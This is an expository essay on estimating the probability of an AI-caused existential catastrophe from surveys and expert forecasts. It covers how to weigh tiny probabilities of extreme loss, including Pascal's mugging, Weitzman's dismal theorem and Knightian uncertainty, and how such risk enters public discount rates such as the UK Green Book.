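Press reports often make the period an estimate covers even less clear. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which could mean four years rather than ten. A 10% risk in every decade would come to about 65% over a century, but Hubinger did not say that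 the risk would stay at that level.

Other individual estimates are conditional or have no date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no stated horizon. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A planner cannot meaningfully average these two numbers or combine them with a forecast for 2100.

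### Who chooses to answer

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. The previous survey had a response rate of 15%, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may have been less inclined to open a survey about its risks, and would have given lower estimates of the risk.

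In the 2024 survey, about 760 people gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. In the worst case, everyone who did not reply would have given less than 10%, and the share of invited researchers holding that view would be about 4% rather than 51%. This is very unlikely, but the survey's data alone cannot rule it out. Grace and colleagues compared participation in 2023 across groups of researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes a bias toward particular backgrounds less likely, but two people with the same job and seniority can still differ in how worried they are.

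The selection might also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since optimism is a reason to join it. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts samples. Several of the most alarming individual estimates have come from these companies, but nobody knows what a full survey of their staff would find.

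The selection effect can be large. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% and a median in the 40–60% band. The paper attributes the difference from AI researchers' answers largely to who chose to attend, but also to a change in wording, the use of answer bands, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

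Interviews with insiders are even less representative. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and called that risk absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

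Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the subject of the AI Impacts questions, arguing that their framing encourages alarm. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts estimates, because a person can put a 10% chance on catastrophe and still worry more, from day to day, about misinformation or jobs. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys' methods, perhaps partly because the write-up of the 2022 survey was brief.

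A larger sample would not solve any of this. Researchers read the same books and hear the same arguments, so 1,580 answers contain far less than 1,580 independent pieces of evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the answers centred on about 10%. These answers are even less independent, because language models learn from human writing, some of which quotes these surveys. The models' agreement with the researchers should not make a planner any more confident in the 10%.

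### Three ways to average five forecasts

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the century at 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.7%, and the median, the middle value, is 3%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the fifth root of their product and converts the result back into a probability, which gives 2.6%.

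The mean is the right choice for a planner who thinks that one of the five forecasters is correct but has no idea which. Each then has a 1 in 5 chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of their forecasts. But the mean depends heavily on the highest forecast. The 50% forecast contributes 10 of the 12.7 percentage points, and if it had been 99%, the mean would be 22.5%.

The median would still be 3% in that case. It is therefore a good summary of what a typical forecaster thinks. It also protects the planner against people who exaggerate or misread the question, because it is not affected by how extreme the outlying estimates are. But if the two most worried people were the best informed, the median would not reflect that.

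The geometric mean of odds gives the gap between 0.1% and 1% about as much weight as the gap between 1% and 10%. This suits forecasts that differ by factors of ten, but it makes the result sensitive to very low forecasts. If the lowest forecast were one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the geometric figure would fall from 2.6% to under 0.2%, while the mean would hardly change. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the result zero.

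The mean is the better starting point for calculating an expected loss, but it gives every forecaster equal weight, so planners would first have to decide whether they agree with that. The median is better for describing expert opinion. In the 2023 survey, the answers from 1,321 people had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, a larger difference than any of the wording effects produced.

### The dispute over using the numbers at all

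Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no record of similar events to draw on, and no tested theory like the physics astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. They have to rely on personal judgement, which deserves trust when the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, but no one has such a record on human extinction.

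A good record on other questions is not much of a substitute, because small probabilities are very hard to check. If a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a 1% chance each and is right, there is a 37% chance that none happens. If the true chance of each is 0.1%, that rises to 90%. Seeing none of the 100 happen therefore does little to show whether the forecaster was right or ten times too high, and few people have made 100 scored forecasts of rare events.

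Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*: a scientific claim has to be one that people can prove or disprove. Hubinger's estimate of slightly over 10% is hard to test. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will fit the estimate, which made survival the likely outcome, and if it is not, nobody will be left to check it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton stood by a figure of 10% within a decade when the BBC asked, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

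The usual reply is that planners cannot avoid using a number, because leaving the risk out amounts to setting it at zero. Leigh accepts in the Australian Treasury lecture that the uncertainty is Knightian, meaning nobody can assign well-founded probabilities. But he argues that giving up cost–benefit analysis for that reason would mean losing a disciplined way to account for how much extinction would destroy.

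The reply is right, but it proves less than it seems to, because a decision usually implies only that the probability lies within some range. If a fund would change its plan only when the risk over the century exceeded 20%, it doesn't need to choose between 0.4% and 10%. If it would change its plan at 2%, the disagreement among forecasters matters a lot, and the fund should admit that it is relying on a contested judgement.

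Narayanan and Kapoor are also writing mainly about governments, which need to justify costly restrictions to people who may reject the forecast. Their argument applies less to savers who act on their own estimate with their own money. Pension trustees fall in between, because they have to explain their decisions to members whose views range from certainty of doom to indifference.

### Forecasters have underestimated AI before

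Forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too cautious. In the 2022 tournament, participants thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but AI systems did so in July 2025. In successive AI Impacts surveys, researchers have also brought forward the year by which they see a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. If forecasters take proper account of the evidence, their revisions should be about as likely to make the dates later as earlier.

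Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had a later expected date in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But since 2022, expected dates have mostly moved earlier.

The superforecasters' record of predicting benchmark scores is not enough reason to conclude that they also underestimated the risk of extinction, or to give their 0.38% estimate little weight. An extinction forecast depends on both whether very powerful AI arrives in time and whether it kills everyone if it does. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of causing extinction if it arrived. Raising the chance of arrival to 100% would only double the total to 0.76%, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement would have to be about what powerful AI does once it exists, and benchmark predictions provide little evidence of how well someone can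 forecast that.

Faster progress could still raise the second judgement, since it leaves less time for safety research. A forecaster who has been surprised several times in the same direction also has reason to be less confident in general. Both are reasons to raise a very low estimate somewhat. Neither shows that the highest estimates are right, and people who were less wrong about the speed of AI don't necessarily know more about its dangers.

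### A range for planning

A planner can defend any estimate from about 0.4% to about 10% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years. If the risk were spread evenly, that would be 0.004% to 0.1% a year. The low end is the superforecasters' median. It is probably a little too low for this purpose, even if their views are right, because it leaves out permanent disempowerment and stops at 2100. The high end is both Ord's figure and the median in the latest survey of AI researchers.

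A plan that needs a single number could use 5%. This is the median answer to the only question in a large survey that covers the outcome and time horizon the planner needs, although it dates from 2023 and the later survey suggests a higher figure. A planner who prefers means to medians, or who gives extra weight to people who work at the AI companies, could reasonably also test the plan at 20%.

This range is based on rough agreement among people who have thought about the subject, most of whom gave their answers before 2025, and not on any measured frequency or tested theory. A planner should therefore distrust any decision that depends on whether the true figure is 3% or 6%, and should be ready to revise the whole range when better evidence arrives.

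## How to weigh a small chance of an extreme loss

The usual way to weigh a risk is to calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1% chance of losing £200,000 has an expected cost of £2,000. Most people would pay somewhat more than £2,000 to avoid that risk, because losing £200,000 hurts more than a hundred times as much as losing £2,000. Economists allow for this by averaging the usefulness of money, which they call utility, instead of the money itself.

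Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size works well for house fires. It is less reliable when the possible loss has no upper limit, because the larger the loss, the more the answer depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate. A 1 in 100 chance of losing one life, a 1 in a billion chance of losing 10 million lives and a 1 in 10^15 chance of losing 10 trillion lives all have an expected cost of 0.01 lives. If the last of these losses were a thousand times larger, perhaps because someone counted people who might live in the distant future, it would outweigh each of the others by a thousand to one. All three would be equal again if its probability were 1 in 10^18, and nobody can tell that probability from 1 in 10^15.

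### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the money, and a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite number of happy days. Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16) to the mugger having these powers and keeping any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days.

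Pascal could justify refusing as long as the probability he gave to a promise being kept fell faster than the promised prize grew. He lost that justification when he agreed to a single probability for every promise, however large. He could have kept lowering the probability, but he would have needed a reason to lower it fast enough to offset every increase in the prize.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem doesn't depend on expected value. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working,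 and the person dies that night.

Any theory of how to value such gambles therefore has one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, ranking a tiny chance of a vast prize above any certain good. It can be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability of winning. Or it can rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first.

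Timidity can require rejecting a clear improvement, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A change to the rules then makes 99% of the winning tickets save 10,000 lives each, while the other 1% save 999. This is clearly better. After 1,000 changes of the same kind, there is a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and the other 1% of winning tickets save nobody. A timid theory has to reject one of these changes, even though each one multiplies the likely number of survivors by ten at the risk of one life.

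The most natural way to be timid is to cap value, so that beyond some point additional good hardly counts. For losses, the cap would mean that beyond some number of deaths, further deaths hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find this version especially hard to believe, but a timid planner who worries about catastrophe would need it.

"Fanaticism" is another name for recklessness, and it has defenders. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson admits that favouring the research feels wrong, even at odds of 1 in 10^100, but argues that every way of avoiding that conclusion is worse. For example, avoiding it can make the right choice depend on events the donor cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient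 Egypt. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends that argument against later critics. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney takes the middle position that a reasonable person's preferences may be incomplete, and so neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

### Why 1 in 100 is a different case

None of this is a reason to dismiss a 1% risk. Suppose a precaution costs £1,000 and removes a risk completely. If the risk is 1 in 100, the precaution is worth buying, on average, when the loss exceeds £100,000, which is less than the price of most British houses. If the risk is 1 in 10^15, the loss has to exceed £10^18, roughly 10,000 years of world output, so only a speculative claim about astronomical value could justify the precaution.

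A planner can reasonably use estimates of about 0.4% to 10% for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. Even the lowest estimate is about four trillion times the 1 in 10^15 probability in the Pascal's mugging case, so someone can reject the mugger's offer and still take a 0.4% risk seriously.

However, people tend to treat the two cases alike. Wilkinson cites studies in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson uses these findings to question people's dislike of fanaticism. They also suggest that someone who calls a 1% risk too small to bother with may be making a common error rather than expressing a considered view.

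The size of a risk also differs from the effect one person can have on it. A £100 donation to safety research might change a 5% risk by only a minute amount. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates this with a mugger in a pub who asks for a pint, relying on plausible claims about how everyday actions might, with a tiny probability, affect humanity's long-term future. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that the case for working on some large risks resembles the case for voting, since one voter is also very unlikely to change the result. This matters less for financial planning, because a saver planning around a 5% risk needs to know its size rather than how much a donation would reduce it.

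### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result without the mugger's fantastic promise, starting from standard economic assumptions and a shortage of data. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) is mainly about global warming, but its short list of comparable "nightmare scenarios" includes runaway computer systems.

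The argument begins with how much people value extra consumption when they are poor. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that people feel the same about gaining or losing a given percentage of their consumption however wealthy they are. Under this assumption, the marginal utility of consumption, or the value of one extra unit, is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to 1% of its original level.

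Set today's consumption at 1 and write Y for its growth between now and the future, measured as a logarithm, so that future consumption is e^Y. Weitzman asks how much consumption people would give up today for one certain extra unit in the future. The answer is the average of the stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world:

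E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)],

where β is slightly below 1 if people favour the present merely because it is sooner.

When growth follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known average μ and a known spread s, the result is finite:

E[M] = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But it is very sensitive to the spread. The table uses η = 2, μ = 1 (people in the future are on course to be about 2.7 times as rich as people today) and β = 1.

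| Spread of growth, s | Units given up today for one sure future unit |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | about 400 |
| 3 | about 8.9 million |

If a planner assigns a 99% chance to a spread of 0.5 and a 1% chance to a spread of 3, the average is about 89,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% case.

In practice, people have to infer the spread from a finite number of observations, which always leaves some probability that it is very large. When Weitzman averages over all the spreads that the data allow, the prediction for growth becomes a Student-t distribution instead of a normal one. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t distribution has fat tails, which means the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its distance from the average, much more slowly than in a normal distribution.

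The average of the stochastic discount factor then depends on whether probability falls faster than marginal utility rises. Suppose the probability falls as the tenth power of distance. Between Y = −10 and Y = −20, it drops by a factor of about 1,000, while marginal utility rises by a factor of about 485 million. More data makes the probability fall faster, but only by raising the power. With a thirtieth power, the probability falls by a larger factor than marginal utility rises between −10 and −20, but between −20 and −40 the rise in marginal utility is more than 100 million times the fall in probability. Because marginal utility rises exponentially, it eventually outpaces the fall in probability whatever the power. The average is therefore infinite, which implies that people would give up any amount of consumption today for one certain unit in the future.

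Weitzman's theorem covers many starting distributions besides the normal. Its conclusion holds for any finite amount of data, provided that relative risk aversion stays above some positive level as consumption falls towards zero and that no limit on the damage is known in advance.

### Nordhaus's objections and a finite value on survival

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agrees in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of probability distributions. But he finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. According to Nordhaus (2010), these conditions concern risk aversion and the structure of uncertainty.

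If a planner has good reason to think that very large spreads are vanishingly unlikely, the tail becomes thin enough for the average to be finite. The average can also be finite if people's relative risk aversion fades away as consumption approaches zero. The infinite average comes entirely from outcomes that nobody has observed. At Y = −10, people would have less than 0.005% of today's consumption, and they would starve long before consumption fell that far.

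Weitzman therefore puts a floor under consumption and derives it from the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this value from what people pay to reduce small risks of dying. For example, if people pay £2,000 each to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the value is £2 million. If λ is the value of survival as a multiple of consumption per head, and η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. Estimates of λ for individuals are roughly 100, which puts the floor at about 1%. Weitzman thinks λ would be much higher for civilisation as a whole, and tries 1,000.

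The amount people would pay is now finite. They would give up at most a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to avoid a probability q of a catastrophe that ends all life, again with η = 2.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share given up if λ = 100 | Share given up if λ = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% |

The 83% for a risk of 0.5% is Weitzman's own example. These shares are less drastic than they look because λ is a multiple of one year's consumption, so each share is a one-time sacrifice from that year's consumption. They never exceed 100%, since people cannot pay more than they have. But in the middle row, a tenfold increase in λ raises the share from a third to five-sixths, and no one knows λ for a civilisation to within a factor of ten. Weitzman responds to the charge that the infinity is an artefact by arguing that removing it leaves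 a large number that depends on an arbitrary floor.

Weitzman responded to Nordhaus directly in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and later wrote that he was more attached to the basic ideas than to the particular form they took (Weitzman 2011). This seems the right way to take the theorem. It shows that when data are scarce and losses have no obvious limit, an analysis that considers only moderate outcomes may leave out most of what matters, though it does not show that society should spend everything it has on safety.

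Weitzman suggests judging each danger by how much people know about it, from data or from theory. Astronomers have tracked asteroids and counted past collisions. Genetically modified crops have a shorter record, but theory gives some reassurance because evolution has already tried countless mutations. In 2009 Weitzman ranked climate change as more worrying than the other nightmare scenarios, including computers, but conceded that this was perhaps little more than intuition. Advanced AI does badly on the same test today because there is little data or theory to provide reassurance.

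Applying the theorem to extinction also requires care. Its infinite result comes from the enormous value of an extra unit of consumption to people who have almost nothing, such as the survivors of a terrible disaster. After extinction, no asset can deliver that unit to anyone, so it is worth nothing to a saver. Weitzman uses the price of a guaranteed future unit of consumption as a general measure of how harmful the uncertainty is, not as advice to save more.

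### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A simpler way to avoid both the mugger and the infinity is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived it. A planner would choose a threshold, perhaps 1 in a million, and ignore any less likely outcome.

Beckstead and Thomas object that the effect of ignoring probabilities below a threshold depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold. But those ten years could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and the rule would then ignore all of them. The same problem arises with AI risk. A planner with a threshold of 0.1% would count a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, but would ignore all of it if an adviser split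 it into eight causes with a probability of 0.05% each.

Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix they call tail discounting. The planner ranks all outcomes from worst to best, rather than judging each one separately, and gives almost no weight to those at either end, up to a small total probability at each end. This deals with the eight causes, because together they make up 0.4% at the bad end of the ranking, which exceeds the threshold. But tail discounting is still a form of timidity, with the drawbacks already described.

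Long horizons create a similar problem that ranking the outcomes within each year does not solve. A 1% risk over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.01% a year. A fund that reviews its risks every year and ignores anything below 0.1% will ignore this one every year, although the total is ten times its threshold. Over a decade, the same risk is just over 0.1%, barely enough to count. In the worst case, the fund ignores a hazard of just under 0.1% a year, which adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

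The obvious remedy is to apply the threshold to the whole period that a decision covers and to all causes of the same result. A fund that promises pensions for 75 years would compare its threshold with the risk over 75 years. The threshold itself would still lack a justification. Weitzman calls such cut-offs arbitrary, and a fund with a threshold of 1% would treat a risk of 0.9% completely differently from one of 1.1%, though nobody can tell the two apart.

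According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, ignoring tiny probabilities protects people against the mugger but does not defeat the case for caring about the distant future. In the case of AI, a reasonable threshold, such as 1 in a million, would exclude the mugger's promise but not a risk of 0.4% over the century. Any threshold high enough to exclude that risk would also exclude the 1 in 300 annual chance of a house fire, and few people would call fire insurance a mistake.

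### Choosing without probabilities

All these methods require the planner to have probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the planner has no well-founded probabilities and may not even know all the possible outcomes. Several decision rules exist for such cases, and they can lead to very different decisions.

Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on backups for its power grid and payment systems, in case an AI system disables them. The table gives the total loss in £ billions, including the cost of the backups. The last column gives each choice's largest regret, which is the most its loss could exceed the loss from the best choice in the same scenario.

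| Choice | No disaster | Survivable disaster | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No backups | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Partial backups | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Full backups | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Under the worst-case rule, the government ignores probability and compares only the largest loss in each row, so it chooses full backups, which have a worst case of £40 billion. Full backups have the lowest expected loss only if the chance of disaster is above 75%, so a government that follows the rule acts as if disaster were that likely.

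Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have. Without backups, the government could lose £100 billion in a disaster when full backups would have kept the loss to £40 billion, a regret of £60 billion. With full backups and no disaster, its regret would be the £40 billion it spent on them. Partial backups are never more than £10 billion worse than the best choice, so they have the smallest maximum regret.

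This rule tends to produce compromises, but the answer can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose a contractor offers a system that prevents all damage and costs £60 billion, with a full refund if disaster strikes. Its largest regret is 60, so the government would not choose it. But the offer lowers the smallest possible loss in a disaster to zero, which raises the largest regret from partial backups to 50. The government would then choose full backups, whose largest regret is still 40.

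A third approach uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the government thinks the chance of disaster is between 1% and 10%, having no backups gives the lowest expected loss throughout the range, so it doesn't need to choose a single figure. If the range extends to 20%, partial backups have the lowest expected loss above about 17%. A cautious government would plan for the top of the range and choose partial backups. Full backups are never the best option in either range.

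If extinction were added to the table, every row would include the same enormous loss, whatever the government had spent on backups. The worst-case rule would then favor having no backups, because extinction would be the worst outcome in every row and the rows would differ only in what the backups cost. The regrets would stay the same. The worst-case rule is therefore a poor guide for anyone who takes extinction seriously, because it ignores the disasters that preparation can make less severe.

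### The Green Book review's two-sided view

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) advise the British Treasury on when to use such rules. They explain that discounting requires well-defined probabilities, and call it "toothless" under Knightian uncertainty. Their possible examples of such uncertainty are catastrophic AI disruption, extreme climate change, nuclear war and very deadly pandemics. The alternative they mention is a form of minimax regret, which they consider theoretically robust but highly complex and largely untested in practice.

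They also warn that people have often misused the label "Knightian uncertainty" to avoid estimating probabilities that are hard, but not impossible, to estimate. They advise accepting arguments from Knightian uncertainty only in very limited cases.

AI risk falls between these two positions. Nobody can justify a single figure for the century, but a planner can start with the range of 0.4% to 10% and compare choices by regret only if the best choice changes within that range. This uses whatever information the estimates contain without treating them as precise.

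### What an investor can lose and what a society can lose

Weitzman's problem arises only when the possible loss has no clear limit. If an uncertainty affects only a small part of a person's or a society's assets, the exposure is limited and the fat tail matters much less. A private investor's financial loss is also limited, since someone with £200,000 in savings can lose at most £200,000. For that person, a 5% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of £10,000, and a 1 in 10^15 chance is an expected loss of far less than a penny. Because the loss is capped, a mugger can't make the second figure large by describing a worse catastrophe.

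The limit applies to money, not hardship. A retired person with no other income who lost all their savings in a survivable disaster could suffer far out of proportion to the sum lost. Investors also value their own and their children's lives more than their portfolios, but no choice of shares or bonds protects those lives from extinction.

A society has no comparable limit. The Australian Treasury lecture describes the loss from extinction as the economy's entire "continuation value", meaning everything that would otherwise have followed. The size of that loss depends on whom the society counts. If it counts only the 8 billion people now alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a chance of 1 in 10^15 means an expected loss of less than a hundred-thousandth of one life. But Leigh cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for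 everyone who has ever lived. If the society counts them too, even a chance of 1 in 10^15 means an expected loss of 1,000 future lives for each person who has ever lived, and the society faces the same problem as Pascal did with the mugger.

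## Putting the risk into a discount rate

The value today of £1 of benefit in 2100 depends mainly on how likely it is that someone will be there to receive it and how badly they will need it. Both enter the calculation through the discount rate. A planner who only wants to know this value can mostly avoid asking how much a society would lose by dying out, which depends on whom the society counts, a question with no agreed answer.

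### Why a hazard works like impatience

The economist Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that an individual who may die before next year has a reason to spend now, even if they are not impatient.

Write u(c) for the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and δ for pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that favours the present merely because it is sooner. An impatient person multiplies wellbeing in year t by exp(−δt). If the person faces a constant hazard of death h, the chance of being alive in year t is exp(−ht). They can only enjoy that year's consumption if they are alive, so its expected value today is

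exp(−δt) × exp(−ht) × u(c) = exp(−(δ + h)t) × u(c).

The two rates add together. A person with an impatience of 0.5% and a hazard of 0.1% therefore makes the same choices as an immortal with an impatience of 0.6%.

Yaari also showed that annuities can cancel this extra impatience for someone with no heirs. An insurer sells annuities to a large group and passes the money of those who die to those who live, so survivors earn roughly r + h instead of the ordinary interest rate r. This works only because people die at different times. If everyone dies at once, there are no survivors to collect the extra return, so a society has to keep the hazard of extinction in its discount rate.

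For a society, the next step is the Ramsey rule, which builds the discount rate from time preference, growth and how fast extra consumption loses value. Suppose consumption per head grows at a rate g, and an extra unit is worth c^(−η) to someone who already consumes c. A project takes one unit today and returns exp(rt) units in year t. By then people are richer, so each unit is worth only exp(−ηgt) as much as a unit today. It also has to be multiplied by exp(−(δ + h)t). The project breaks even when the exponents cancel, which happens at

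r = δ + h + ηg.

A 10% chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly, adds about 0.1 percentage points to this rate, and a 5% chance adds 0.05 points. Both are small next to the other terms. If η is 1.25, raising the growth forecast from 1% to 1.75% adds more than 0.9 points. Still, an extra 0.1 points a year reduces the value of a benefit in year 100 by 9.5%.

The derivation assumes that the planner's decision does not change h. This assumption holds for a railway or a pension, but not for a project meant to prevent extinction.

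Analysts can also easily count the hazard twice, by reducing the expected benefit and raising the discount rate as well. An analyst who expects £100 of benefit in year 100 if people survive, and estimates a 90.5% chance of survival, can either enter £90.50 and leave the discount rate alone, or enter £100 and add 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

### Stern's 0.1% and the Green Book's 1%

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government used almost exactly this reasoning. Stern thought it unethical to give people's wellbeing less weight merely because they are born later. He discounted future wellbeing only because those people might never exist, and he set the rate at 0.1% a year. Taken literally, this rate implies that humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century.

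With expected growth of 1.3% and η equal to 1, Stern's discount rate came to 1.4%, at which £100 in a hundred years is worth about £25 today. Nordhaus and other critics objected strongly to a rate this low, but mainly because it allowed so little for impatience, not because of the estimate of extinction risk. If Stern had set the extinction risk to zero, the £25 would have been £27.

Stern's rate of 0.1% a year covered every cause of extinction, and he chose it long before the current concern about AI. It amounts to about 10% over a century, which happens to match the top of the 0.4% to 10% range for existential catastrophe from AI alone. A planner who accepts 10% for AI and thinks nuclear war and engineered pandemics add to it should therefore use a higher rate than Stern's.

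The British government's discount rate included a catastrophe term ten times as large. In HM Treasury's guidance of February 2026, the 3.5% rate consisted of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with η equal to 1) and 1% for "catastrophic risk" (L in the formula). If L were simply the annual chance of extinction, the rate would imply that humanity had a 74% chance of lasting 30 years and about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred.

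Nobody in government seems to have believed that. Freeman and Groom explain that L was supposed to cover existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities". A project can become obsolete without any catastrophe. A new road is obsolete if the factory it serves closes, and a hospital scanner is obsolete if a better one comes out. If extinction accounted for 0.1 points of L, as in Stern's rate, the other two would have made up 0.9 points.

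L is therefore not an official estimate of the chance of doom, although its name suggests that it is. Because nobody divided L into separate risks, nobody could say how much of it already accounted for AI, or whether to raise it when AI began to look more dangerous.

### What the 2026 review changed

The independent review that Freeman and Groom delivered on 30 June 2026 took the formula apart. It drew on a survey, panels of academics and British consumption data going back to 1830. The new formula for a risk-free rate is

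0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

The first term, pure time preference, is unchanged. The second is the growth term. Freeman and Groom thought the old growth figure of 2%, the average from 1949 to 1999, was out of date, so they cut it to 1.5%, in line with official long-term forecasts. They also raised η from 1 to 1.25. The last term, which is new, lowers the rate to allow for rare economic disasters and happens to cancel pure time preference exactly.

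Freeman and Groom call the Ramsey rule a pragmatic simplification. They compare its result, 1.875%, with the real yields on government bonds, their survey and guidance from other countries, and then settle on 2%. Rounding the official rate up to 2% adds 0.125 percentage points, more than the 0.105 points that a 10% chance of extinction over the century would add. The rounding is also larger than an AI hazard of either 0.03% or 0.08%, so choosing between those two figures changes the rate by less than the rounding did.

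They then add 1% for the risk of a typical public project, which brings the standard rate to 3%. This 1% is still labelled L, but it is now what economists call a systematic risk premium. Most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well, because roads and ports get more use then. Their benefits therefore tend to be small when people are poor and would value them most, and the premium is a penalty for that.

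The evidence for setting this premium at exactly 1% is mixed. Welfare models that allow for rare disasters support about 0.5%, while the returns private investors demand suggest 1.9%. Survey answers were close to 1%, and comparable foreign guidance mostly ranges from zero to 2%. Freeman and Groom had already defended the 1% "catastrophe" adjustment as a premium for risk in *Discounting for environmental accounts* (2016).

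They recommend splitting up what L used to contain. Officials would allow for obsolescence when they estimate a project's benefits and leave individual mortality out of the rate, while disaster risk would go into the new −0.5% term and the premium. No separate term for human extinction remains, so the 3% rate does not include an official view on whether humanity will survive. Leaving that term out has little effect on the appraisal of a bypass, because a realistic one would be at most 0.1 percentage points.

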